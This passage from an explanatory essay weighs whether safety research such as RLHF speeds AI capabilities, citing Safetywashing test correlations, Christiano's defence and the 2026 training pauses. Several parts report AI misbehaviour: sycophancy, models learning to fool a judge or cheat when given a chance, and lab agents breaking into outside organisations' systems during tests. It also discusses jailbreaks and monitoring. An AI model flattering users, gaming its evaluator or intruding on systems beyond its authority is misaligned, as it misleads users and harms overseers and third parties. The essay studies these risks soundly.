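When asked how their work might do harm, SuperHF's developers pointed to adoption. RLHF is hard to get working, which may have kept it within large laboratories. In their experiments, the reward rose in 85% of SuperHF training runs but 15% of RLHF runs. They worried that a method this easy would make chatbots more usable, create hype and attract investment. Critics think RLHF sped up AI in the same way, and comparing test scores before and after training would not reveal this effect.

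Both teams were fairly candid, but neither estimated how large the harm might be. They also filled in the questionnaire after finishing the work, too late for their answers to affect whether they did it.

### Safety scores that measure capability

Researchers can follow the rule only if they have a safety test that measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests meet this condition in *Safetywashing*. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for their rule, but it provides measurements that their earlier paper lacked.

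Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They put results from 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and language on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in results across the 26 chat models they studied.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Their measure was Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

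$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two and the bottom two change places, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

Higher scores in these tests mean safer behaviour:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
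|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two chatbots | 62% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −50% |
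| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the tests of alignment with human preferences, look much like the capability tests, which had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

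The paper is weaker evidence about what preference tuning does to a model. If tuning added ten points to every chat model's MT-Bench score, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. A high correlation shows that differences between chat models mostly follow capability, but it doesn't measure an improvement they all share. Capability also can't explain why people preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

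Researchers could get around the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because researchers have dropped such rules before when a test became popular. They would rather have tests that separate safety from capability by design, and their best example is calibration. The Brier score, a common measure of it, has two parts. If $c$ is a model's stated confidence and $a(c)$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the score for a simple right-or-wrong forecast is

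$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big].$$

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both score zero on the first part of the Brier score, which measures calibration. They score 0.24 and 0.09 on the second part, so the more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score despite being no better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error, which uses only the first part, had a 20% correlation. Chat models had higher calibration error than base models.

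### Reasons to build RLHF anyway

Christiano thinks that safety researchers were right to develop RLHF, mainly because they could build on it. When he started at OpenAI in 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. But several more ambitious safety proposals rely on such judgements. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate another system's work. Neither could get far until researchers had trained a model on ordinary human feedback.

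A working method also lets researchers study how it fails. Christiano argues that a warning that RLHF won't fix some speculative problem persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Gao and colleagues needed reward models to train against in order to trace how too much training makes answers worse. Other defenders of the research add that a new alignment method should do better than RLHF, and that nobody can check this without a good version of RLHF to compare it with.

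Hendrycks and Mazeika reject a similar argument, made by some researchers, that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable systems and then study those. The disagreement is partly about how long the wait would be. If companies would have produced RLHF within months, waiting would have delayed safety research only slightly. If they would have needed years, the work on debate and on reward hacking would have started much later, with less time left before powerful AI.

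Another point in RLHF's favour is its low alignment tax, which was a goal of Ouyang and colleagues. Companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method that sacrifices little capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this principle and advise researchers to reduce the capability lost to safety features. It is difficult to follow that advice without some risk of also advancing general capabilities.

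Some safety researchers also hoped to move AI companies away from fully automated rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems. They thought human feedback was a better guide to what people want. That benefit has only partly lasted, since RLVR has brought automated rewards back on a very large scale.

### An analogy with taxes

Christiano also objects to the idea of slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying taxes stays painful and voters oppose new taxes. That might make sense for someone who only wants low taxes, but it is probably counterproductive for someone who wants taxes to do less harm.

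The analogy works against a campaign to keep AI unhelpful, because users would put up with worse products and the delay might be short. It works less well against a researcher who picks another project, because declining to improve the tax code is different from lobbying against its improvement. The value of a delay also differs between taxes and AI. A country can correct a bad tax law later, but people who worry about existential risk think that some mistakes with AI would be permanent. For them, a delay could be valuable even if it made products worse, provided that researchers used the time well.

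Christiano doesn't defend all research on RLHF. He says that improving it is not automatically progress in alignment, or even good on balance, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He is most interested in these:

- failures so rare or so serious that developers can't wait for examples to train on
- questions where people can't easily judge the answers and nothing else provides feedback
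- cases where a model seems to know something, or to know what people want, and doesn't act on it
- small, deliberate demonstrations of the most dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat

He also concedes that if training on human evaluations can't lead to safe AI even with many improvements, then most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

A related worry is that RLHF hides problems. It trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, so it may leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Christiano replies that researchers can still study the problems RLHF would hide by training models without it, or with deliberately weak supervision. He also doubts that visible problems would force companies to find deep solutions, because companies would try many other quick fixes first.

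### Leaving it to the companies

Some safety researchers accept that RLHF is useful but think others should work on it. AI companies need models that do what customers want, so they will pay for this research themselves. On this view, safety researchers should work out where human feedback will fail and look for remedies. For example, a model might learn to do whatever earns approval rather than what people would want if they knew all the facts.

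Hendrycks and Mazeika's general advice supports the same conclusion. They recommend choosing problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Neglect matters because one more person makes less difference in a crowded field. By that standard, the argument for working on RLHF was much stronger in 2017, when few people were doing so, than after ChatGPT.

But a company may want only part of what safety requires. One participant in these discussions cited Redwood Research, a non-profit that tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. A company selling a chatbot may be satisfied once failures are rare enough for its customers, while a safety researcher may want to know whether they can be made a thousand times rarer. Another participant, who defended the early work on RLHF, guessed that safety researchers should now spend little additional time on refinements such as getting the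 same result from fewer comparisons.

### What the rule recommends now

Companies now do post-training as part of ordinary product work, so a safety researcher who finds a slightly cheaper way to collect preferences will probably add little to capabilities and bring little benefit. The larger downside is that the researcher could have spent that time on safety research instead.

The rule favours work on problems that don't go away as models improve, such as sycophancy. In Ren and colleagues' tests, sycophancy was worse in more capable models and in models trained with more compute, so companies can't expect to fix it by scaling up. They may also have little commercial reason to fix it if customers like being agreed with. The rule also favours work on resisting jailbreaks, because more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

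The choice is harder for scalable oversight, which covers debate, recursive reward modelling and other ways of supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided. Christiano's list includes this problem, and safety may well depend on solving it. But better ways of judging AI's work also provide a better reward signal, which companies want in order to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. Ren and colleagues found that two tests often used in this research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 78% and 89% with capability. They say that many methods developed on such tests are really general ways of making models more accurate.

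Research on a judge that is good at spotting persuasive but false arguments could produce a safeguard, a more capable model or a more deceptive one. If a company uses the judge to check finished answers, fewer falsehoods reach users. If the company also trains a model against the judge, the model may learn to argue more soundly, or it may learn to fool the judge. Christiano expects work of this type to keep making AI more useful and to attract the same objections as RLHF, but he tentatively supports it.

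A critic of OpenAI's early plan to automate alignment research pointed out that this reasoning is easy to abuse, because a company can describe almost any gain in capability as help for alignment researchers. Ren and colleagues similarly warn that people often treat work as safety research because a safety team did it. Measuring the effects on both safety and capability makes such claims easier to check, though it doesn't remove the temptation to make them.

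### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, for safety reasons, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and that month the company announced that it had also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

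Neither company was trying to reduce a capability externality. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's decision. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Early evidence also suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do during training and testing, not about whether its methods would help or provoke its rivals.

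OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its training systems and monitor more of its models' activity. Help Net Security reports that these changes caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The pause also delayed some safety research, which needs the same systems, so OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved projects to more secure systems.

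In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument much earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and was releasing models more slowly as a result.

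The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. A safety case of this kind could show that a training run is unlikely to cause a disaster, but it would not address whether the resulting model will lead competitors to speed up their work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule is harder to apply when a company won't continue training until it has good monitoring. Research on monitoring seems to be what they recommend, since it catches bad behaviour without improving a model's answers. But under such a requirement, better monitoring lets the company continue sooner. The research then speeds up AI without adding capability to any particular model, so comparing models' test scores would not reveal the effect. Whether this is harmful depends on what the company would have done without the research. If it would have resumed training anyway,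 the research made the run safer without speeding it up. If it would have waited, the research shortened a delay that existed only because the training wasn't yet safe enough.
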